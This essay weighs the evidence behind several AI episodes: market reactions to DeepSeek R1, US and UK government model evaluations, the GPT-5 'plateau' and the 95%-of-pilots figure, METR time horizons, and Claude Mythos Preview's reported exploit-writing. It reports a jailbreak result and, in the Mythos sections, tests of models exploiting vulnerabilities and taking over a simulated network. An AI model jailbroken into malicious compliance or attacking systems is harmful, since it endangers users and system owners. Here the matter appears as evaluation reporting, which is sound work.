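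Share prices contain information about expected profits, not directly about AI capability. Shares in companies exposed to AI usually rose when a strong model came out, but R1 sent chip shares down. Seven months later, AI shares fell on the opposite worry, that progress was stalling. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied government bonds around 47 model releases. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open-weight ones. He found no meaningful difference based on a model's score or how close it came to the best one available. His sample is small, and he warns that release dates may coincide with other news. Still, if the reaction depends on the licence and not on the score, nobody can infer the score from the reaction.

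In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) found that the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, as it had after R1, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The biggest losers were the Chinese laboratories Zhipu AI, down 35.1%, and MiniMax, down 17.1%. K3 cost customers nearly as much as its American rivals, so Taboga thinks investors learned from it about a new competitor, whereas from R1 they had learned about costs. Both episodes fell in earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a renewed US–Iran war, so he does not claim to have isolated the effect of either model.

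The January fall was a poor forecast of chip demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and Taboga argues that cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Selling could still have been reasonable, since a one-in-three risk usually does not come true. Not everyone who dismissed the fall had a good reason. A portfolio manager whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares told Reuters that the sell-off was an over-reaction because DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers, not data centres. He was right about Nvidia's sales, but his reasoning was wrong, because the phone app sends users' questions to a model running on data-centre chips.

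Nvidia praised R1 on the day its share price fell. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that the company called it "an excellent AI advancement" and an example of test-time scaling, in which a model does more computation while answering. The praise suited Nvidia because models that compute more need more chips.

### What the tests found

The US government published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including private ones it had built. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more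 tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's test is independent and much better evidence than a share price, but it doesn't settle January's claim that R1 had matched OpenAI's o1. CAISI would have had to run those two models side by side to test that. The American models it tested included GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the results show who led in September. The cost finding is about using the models and doesn't test the $5.6 million figure for training. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results by saying that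 American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". His department had an interest in saying so, but readers can discount his wording and still take the numbers seriously.

Testers also express the gap in months, as the time since the leading American model with the same score came out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), both cover V4 Pro. AISI also tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

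| Model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 |

DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures can both come from accurate scores because they are based on different sets of tests. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check its own set-up, but it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. V4 Pro nearly equalled the strongest American model on competition mathematics, but scored 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI's estimate is the better guide to overall ability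 because DeepSeek chose which tests to report, though that estimate would also change with a different mix of fields.

V4 Pro supported DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, costing less than a comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved.

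AISI found that the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned against assuming that the same was true of other abilities, or that open models would soon match the much larger jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

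## GPT-5, the "95% of AI pilots fail" report and talk of a plateau, August 2025

In August 2025 many commentators, investors and officials came to believe that AI progress had stalled. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and it disappointed many users. Eleven days later Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. People soon treated the two stories as one, although the first was about what a new model could do and the second was about whether companies made money from the models they already had.

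### The launch

Sam Altman had raised expectations for GPT-5. In January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his view in August that the term was not useful. At a briefing for the launch, he claimed that GPT-5 could create an entire piece of software instantly and on demand, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). The name also raised expectations, because GPT-4 had been a very large advance on GPT-3.

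GPT-5 was a good model but not a leap of that size. It solved 74.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and roughly matched its competitors on several other tests. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it was well behind Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The blogger TheZvi wrote in the essay *GPT-5* that everyone could agree that OpenAI had overhyped the release and that it improved less on OpenAI's previous models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. His concession deserves some weight because he argues in the rest of the essay that progress had not slowed.

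Many of the complaints were about the service. TBPN Digest's *GPT-5 is facing a reverse DeepSeek moment* (2025) lists usage limits, missing features, the loss of older models and a broken router. "GPT-5" was several models under one name, and the router was the software that chose which one answered. When it failed, people got the fast, weaker model, so some people who judged OpenAI's best model had not used it. Usage limits are also poor evidence of a stall, since a company short of chips has to impose them however good its model is.

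Critics nevertheless drew conclusions about the whole field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had predicted disappointment for years, called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport quoted him in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, which asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while. Newport pointed out that the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. This argument was more serious than the complaints about the router because it concerned how models improve. A Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, focused on the rollout and asked how anyone could trust a company that managed a launch so badly with the most powerful technology in history. That is a fair question about OpenAI's management, but it has little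 to do with how capable the next model would be.

### What White House advisers concluded

On 9 August David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. He was referring to the prediction that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He added that he did not deny the progress and that the situation could change. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval.

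The similar scores were good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025. They were almost no evidence about the speed of progress, because five companies can stay level while all of them advance quickly. Sacks's wording mostly respected this distinction, but Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further. In a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, he called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

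One model cannot prove that unless somebody had forecast that this particular model would be AGI. A commenter called Prinz replied that the supposed proof depended on which model OpenAI named GPT-5, since the company could have given that name to o3 four months earlier or saved it for the reasoning model that had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown and see preparing for powerful AI as less urgent. That is plausible, but the launch cannot explain the administration's general attitude, because Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, seven months before GPT-5. Officials who already wanted fewer rules had a reason to welcome signs of a slowdown, so their reaction is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

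### What the measurements showed

Independent measurements were available almost at once. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and labels each task with the time a skilled person would need. The model attempts each task several times and passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

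Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

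In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons with more tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of figures, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | METR's first estimate | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
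| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Since 2019 the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend from o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 gives about 140 minutes on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and METR measured 138. The method is too imprecise to expect such a close match, but GPT-5 was on the trend that people said it had ended. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 for GPT-5. Users had already received much of that gain through the models released in between, so GPT-5 felt like a small step.

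None of these figures is precise. The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap so much that the two models alone could not show progress. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, more than the 47% gap between o3 and GPT-5 on the original tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not support. The case against a stall therefore rests on the whole series, in which the horizon grew about sixtyfold in less than two and a half years, too large a rise to result from errors of the size that METR describes.

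The research institute Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which places models that took different tests on one scale by estimating how hard each of many benchmarks is and how able each model is. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 scored 150, a record at its release, compared with 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Scores rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5. These rates depend on which models are compared, and a single index can hide a lack of progress in a particular field.

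Both measures use tasks with a clear right answer. Someone who mostly used a chatbot to draft emails might have noticed no improvement in August 2025 and been right, because the older models already drafted emails well.

### Where the 95% came from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported the 95% figure for failing pilots in *The GenAI Divide*, a report for NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

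The "95% of AI pilots fail" report covers how far organisations had got with AI tools made for a particular task. About 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. So 80% had never run a pilot, and among those that had, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did much better, as 50% of organisations had piloted them and 40% had put them into use.

On 18 August, Estrada (2025) broke the story in Fortune with *MIT report*, whose headline said that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. The mistake was already in the report by Challapally and colleagues, which used the 5% figure for four different things: organisations with any return, pilots that earned millions, custom tools that reached production, and enterprises with AI built into their work at scale. Estrada's article also gave a success rate of about 67% for tools that companies bought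 from specialist vendors, and a third of that, about 22%, for tools they built themselves. No mixture of those rates comes to 5%, which should have raised doubts. Perhaps "success" meant only reaching deployment in one place and making money in the other, but a reader of the article could not have known that.

The report's definition of success varies. In one place, a tool succeeds if users or executives have said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means getting beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the effect on returns is measured six months after the pilot. Under either definition, a tool that broke even or saved a little time would fail, so "zero return" overstates the finding. Challapally and colleagues admit that six months may be too short for complex systems, and that their figures come from individual interviews, not company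 accounts.

The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed for the report, it represents two or three of them. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of organisations that succeeded is about 1% to 16%. About ten organisations had run pilots, and if three of those succeeded, the interval for the pilot success rate is 7% to 65%.

Wiblin (2026) argued against the headline in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He found it impressive that a quarter of pilots had met such a high bar. But that quarter comes from the same handful of companies and is as uncertain as the 95%, as he partly acknowledged when he said the study could teach us nothing new about AI. His point about conflicts of interest is stronger. All four people behind the report were working on AI agents, and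 the report names agents that learn, and NANDA's own framework, as the remedy for the failures it describes.

He also said that no copy of the report was public when the story spread. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that month that readers had to fill in a form to get it, but Ramel (2025), in *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide*, wrote on 19 August that it was available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Few of those who repeated the figure seem to have looked for the report. Estrada had given the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, and other outlets repeated her numbers, although Fortune (2025) printed the correct ones the next day.

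Challapally and colleagues did not test any model, and their findings provide almost no evidence about whether AI had stopped improving. They wrote that the divide between successful and unsuccessful companies did not seem to come from model quality, and they blamed tools that do not learn from feedback or fit into existing work. But in their own survey, worries about output quality were the second most common barrier. They also found that people at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

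### The figure and the share falls

On Tuesday 19 August, the day after Estrada's article, the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune's *Just don’t call it an AI bubble* (2025). Technology shares fell again on Wednesday. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, linked the falls to the study and to Altman's remark that investors were overexcited. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had been talking about privately held start-ups, not the listed companies whose shares were falling, and suspected that investors were looking for reasons to sell.

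The study probably contributed to the sell-off. Tairov quotes a trader who told the *Financial Times* that the story "scares people". But Bitcoin also fell 2.7% on the Tuesday, and its value does not depend on whether companies' AI tools pay off, so part of the selling looks like a general retreat from risky assets. Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* suggests that an older criticism, that AI shares had become too expensive, may have been the larger factor. Over August as a whole, the Nasdaq 100 lost only 0.16%, while the broader S&P 500 gained 3.56%, according to Fortune's *Tech stocks head south* (2025).

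The falls in share prices then became part of the figure's reputation. Even Wiblin, who thought the study worthless, introduced it as a myth that had moved global markets. Traders who sold because of the headline knew no more about AI pilots than its other readers, so their selling was not evidence that it was true. As with Nvidia in January, share prices reflected expected profits rather than what the models could do.

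In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown and that valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The warning was about prices, and the committee could have given it while expecting AI to improve quickly, because investors can overpay even for a technology that works.

### Capability and profits a year later

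Newport's question about a plateau can be answered with results from the following year's models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which also describes correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is fragile, and drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Even that is twice GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes, which METR calculated before the correction.

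By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which made its measure much less useful for judging how fast the best models were improving. Epoch's index still works at that level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on it in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a faster rise than from o1 to GPT-5. GPT-5 did fall short of Altman's promises, as people said in August 2025, but those who concluded that progress had stopped were wrong.

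The sceptics' other claim, that companies were seeing little measurable return, has held up much better. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, about the same share as a year earlier. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over that year. A low share of firms reporting an effect on earnings is almost no evidence that models have stopped improving, because that share hardly moved even as models improved and large firms used them more.

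McKinsey's figure does matter to investors, but it counts firms and does not measure how much any of them gained, so the total gain could grow while the share of firms stayed flat. Its 37% is also about seven times NANDA's 5%, largely because McKinsey counts any effect on earnings, while NANDA requires a marked and sustained effect from a custom tool. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that business users say they save 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI sells the product, and the users estimated their own savings. Even if the figure is accurate, profits could stay flat, because employees may spend the saved time on work that brings in no revenue, or competitors may save the same time and cut their prices.

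## Claude Mythos Preview and the bank regulators, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release it to the public. On the same day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several large American banks to warn them about the model.

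Users could compare GPT-5 with OpenAI's promises within hours of its launch. Hardly anyone could try Mythos Preview, so at first the public had little to judge it by except Anthropic's account and the behaviour of people who had heard it.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it kept back

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills, and Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had both. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, and that only the most skilled people were still better than AI at this work.

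*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence. The researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, to write exploits for known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They explain in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between a hijacked web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. The comparison is still informative because both models faced the same simplified target.

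Outsiders could check very little of the rest. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". For some of the undisclosed flaws they published hashes, short codes computed from a file. When Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that file in April. Until then outsiders can't check the contents, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty. Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers.

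The figure of "thousands" was mostly the model's own count. Security contractors had checked 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues said what the total would be if the remaining reports were as good. But Anthropic sends the reports that look most serious to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models. That was a sensible reason to restrict access, but it meant that critics outside the project could not test the model, and that much of the public argument relied on reactions instead of results.

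The restriction is some evidence of what Anthropic believed, since the company gave up sales. Bluffing would also have been risky, because about 50 organisations had the model, including Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. If it had been no better than its predecessors, somebody would probably have revealed that within weeks. The partners' praise in the announcement is weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose the quotations and was offering up to $100 million of free use.

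### The precedent of GPT-2

Sceptics of the claim about Mythos Preview could point to GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August, and in August two computer scientists released their own replica of the full model. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many people remember the episode as a false alarm or a publicity stunt. Some of the same people were involved in both decisions to hold a model back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, was then OpenAI's policy director. This history is a reason to examine the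 claim about Mythos Preview carefully, but it is not evidence of what a different model can do seven years later. The newer claim was also easier to check, because the people who maintain a program can usually tell whether a reported flaw is real, while nobody in 2019 could measure the harm that fluent text would do.

### What the officials and bankers had seen

Regulators in several countries held meetings about the model within about two weeks. Most of the people who attended had never used it.

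| Date | Reaction | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| About a week before 7 April | Vice President JD Vance and Bessent question the heads of AI and security companies by phone | Anthropic had briefed the administration |
| 7 April | Bessent and Powell meet five bank chiefs | The Treasury apparently had none; none of the five banks was a named partner |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada and the main Canadian banks meet | None reported |
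| 12–22 April | British regulators consult the national cybersecurity agency and then meet banks | AISI, a separate government body, tested the model |
| Week of 13 April | Finance ministers and central bankers discuss it at the IMF's spring meetings | US banks were testing it; most European regulators could not |

American officials heard about the model before the public did. Clark confirmed in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) that the company had briefed the administration. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that a White House briefing on Mythos had increased Vance's concern. Amodei was on the call that Vance and Bessent held a week before the announcement, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on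 CNBC.

So Bessent had better information than the minister in the waterworks case, who knew only what was in the news. But much of it came from the company that made the claim, and he does not seem to have had a test of his own. On 16 April officials were still negotiating for access, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) named the Treasury among the agencies that could use the model to find companies' vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), which implies that they had not yet done so. Anthropic's announcement presents the restriction as the company's own plan, so Hassett also made a company decision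 sound more like a government precaution.

Most of the bankers summoned were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest American lenders. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, which summarises CNBC's reporting, reports that the invitation reached them around a dinner early that week. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the meeting was a last-minute addition to their calendars but that there was "no rush to Washington". The meeting was a precaution that required little effort, and Bessent could reasonably have taken it while thinking that Anthropic was probably exaggerating.

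American Banker also reported that Anthropic executives attended the meeting and that it took place at the White House. Bloomberg and Hassett both placed it at the Treasury, and Bloomberg's list of participants does not include Anthropic. If the executives did attend, the bankers heard the claim from the company that made it, with two senior officials present, which would have made the claim more impressive without adding evidence.

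The chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not. His was the only bank among the named partners, and therefore the one most likely to have results. He said the following week that the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". That remark is better evidence than the meeting, because his bank was using the model and a bank gains little by telling customers that software is vulnerable. Other large banks had also begun testing by then. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) places the start of their internal tests after the administration's intervention that week, so the meeting may have done some good by getting more banks to test the model themselves.

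The Canadian meeting was more routine than the headlines implied. The Bank of Canada's spokesperson told Karadeglija (2026) that the bank's resiliency group had met "to share information and perspectives" about developments in cybersecurity. The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) noted that the meeting followed a similar move by American policymakers earlier in the week. The wish not to look negligent, Kuran and Sunstein's reputational insurance, explains the timing at least as well as private knowledge does.

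At the IMF meetings, concern about Claude Mythos Preview displaced the Middle East conflict and private credit from many conversations. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us", and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that no governance framework existed for it, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). According to the same article, European regulators and executives complained that they had been unable to test the model. One senior banker said that the matter was obviously serious if the company's statements were true, but that it was "too early to know".

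Two other official reactions deserve more weight. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two sides were fighting in court. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 21 April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview. The agency employs specialists who could judge the model, and its parent department had reason to avoid the company, so the agency was much more likely to use the model if it was good. Similarly, the officials who sought access did so even though some in their administration regarded Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters", in Axios' phrase. But curiosity can explain a request for access more easily than continued use.

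The same article reported that Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on the model, but that the agency did not have it. Someone who heard only that "the US government" had taken Mythos seriously could not have known which parts of the government had run the model and which had only been briefed.

### People who cited the meeting

TJ Marlin, whose company Guardrail Technologies works on AI security, told American Banker that when the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair felt compelled to pull five chief executives out of other meetings, "that is the moment they are legally documenting that, 'You were told.'" He said banks should treat the meeting as a legal trigger, because the most dangerous position was now to have heard the warning and have no documented response. This may be sound legal advice, and it applies whether or not the model is as capable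 as claimed. It also shows how a bank that doubts the claim can end up spending money as if it were true, and outsiders will then see the bank as another alarmed institution. Marlin also said Bessent had briefed the bankers on the inadequacy of AI companies' own safeguards, whereas Hassett had said only that the officials went through the cyber risks.

Other advisers adopted the claim more quietly. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent clients a memo titled *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The title reports the meeting accurately, but the subtitle states as fact that the model can exploit critical software and that this ability endangers all companies. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Securities, read the event more carefully. He told American Banker that regulators took the risk seriously and were making sure big banks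 were ready, but that he did not think a systemic crisis was imminent.

The doubters were no more rigorous at first. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reported that within days Alex Stamos, a security expert at the start-up Corridor, called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam described a "relatively normal LLM release". Even if Stamos was right about the marketing, Anthropic's claims about the model could still have been true. Clark himself said that the model was ahead of the curve but not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026).

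### What outside testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute had its own access to the model. The central test in its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On a separate set of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

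The score came from a test in which testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems in front of the machinery. Anthropic reported in May that the institute had since seen the model solve both simulations.

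The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so the 95% interval for its true success rate on that network is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The first full completion is still informative, because none of the model's predecessors had completed the network in any attempt.

Two academic benchmarks released in the following weeks measured how well AI models write exploits. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old, patched flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. ExploitGym, led by researchers at several universities in the United States and Germany, uses 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the results for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

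| Test | Conditions | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Run by AISI; no active defenders | 3 of 10 complete; 22 of 32 steps on average | Opus 4.6: none complete; 16 steps on average |
| ExploitBench | Run by Anthropic, checked by the benchmark's makers; the flaw and its patch supplied | Full control in 21 of 41 cases | Other models with the same harness: none |
| ExploitGym | Run by Anthropic; the flaw supplied, some defences off, two-hour limit | 157 of 898 | Opus 4.6: 15 |

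Anthropic ran its own models in both benchmarks, so they are not fully independent tests. ExploitBench is closer to independent, because software scores each attempt and its makers checked Anthropic's transcripts. One other model reached full control in 2 of the 41 cases, with the help of a proprietary harness. In ExploitGym, a second model could frequently write exploits for the Linux kernel, according to Cheng and colleagues. Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's lead was therefore large on average but not complete.

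A tenfold rise between Anthropic's models is unusual, even allowing for who ran the trials, and is hard to reconcile with Naam's description of the release as "relatively normal." The AISI simulation shows a smaller improvement, from 16 to 22 steps, which fits his view better. Quoting only one of the three rows can make the model look either revolutionary or routine.

### Eight small models and one patched function

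AISLE, a security company that had been finding flaws with AI since the middle of 2025, published the most influential sceptical test. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took the code containing each flaw that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models with some background. All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had found and exploited, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). The models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One recovered the whole chain of reasoning, one came close, and another described the code as robust.

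Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, wrote that the results Anthropic described were real, and that his experiments did not show that open models could discover and exploit such a flaw from start to finish. He argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which directs it to the right code, checks its answers and turns them into accepted repairs. AISLE sells such a system. Anthropic's set-up also narrows the search, since it starts each copy of the model on a different file. But Mythos Preview still had to choose among the files and find the flaw inside one, whereas Fort gave his models the right function and a description of what it did.

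A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the repaired function, which the first version of the study had not tested, and the model reported a vulnerability there as well. Fort added a test of this on 9 April, running six models three times each on both versions of the function. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

An alarm from these models therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Three of the six raised an alarm every time on both versions of the code, so their ratio was 1. If one function in a thousand contains a serious flaw and a model raises false alarms on two thirds of sound code, a reviewer would read more than 600 false reports for each real one. Recently repaired code is probably harder to clear than ordinary code, so the false alarm rate in practice would be lower, but a perfect detection score is little use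 for judging a tool unless that rate is also reported. One model got all six runs right, but three correct answers on repaired code don't rule out frequent false alarms.

Fort published the new results and agreed that they were a fair test. American Banker wrote that "independent testing" suggested Mythos Preview's abilities were not exclusive to Anthropic, but did not mention that Fort had isolated the code beforehand or that AISLE was a competitor. AISLE had tested other models on one part of the job and had not tested Mythos Preview, but readers could easily take its study for a test that Anthropic's model had failed.

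The security writer Bruce Schneier made a stronger claim in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The tests above do not refute him directly, since both benchmarks gave models the flaw and measured whether they could exploit it. Anthropic itself says that other models are good at finding flaws. But his denial needs evidence as much as Anthropic's assertion does, and his post offers no test. His complaint that Anthropic asks people to trust unpublished data is better founded.

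### Flaws in real software

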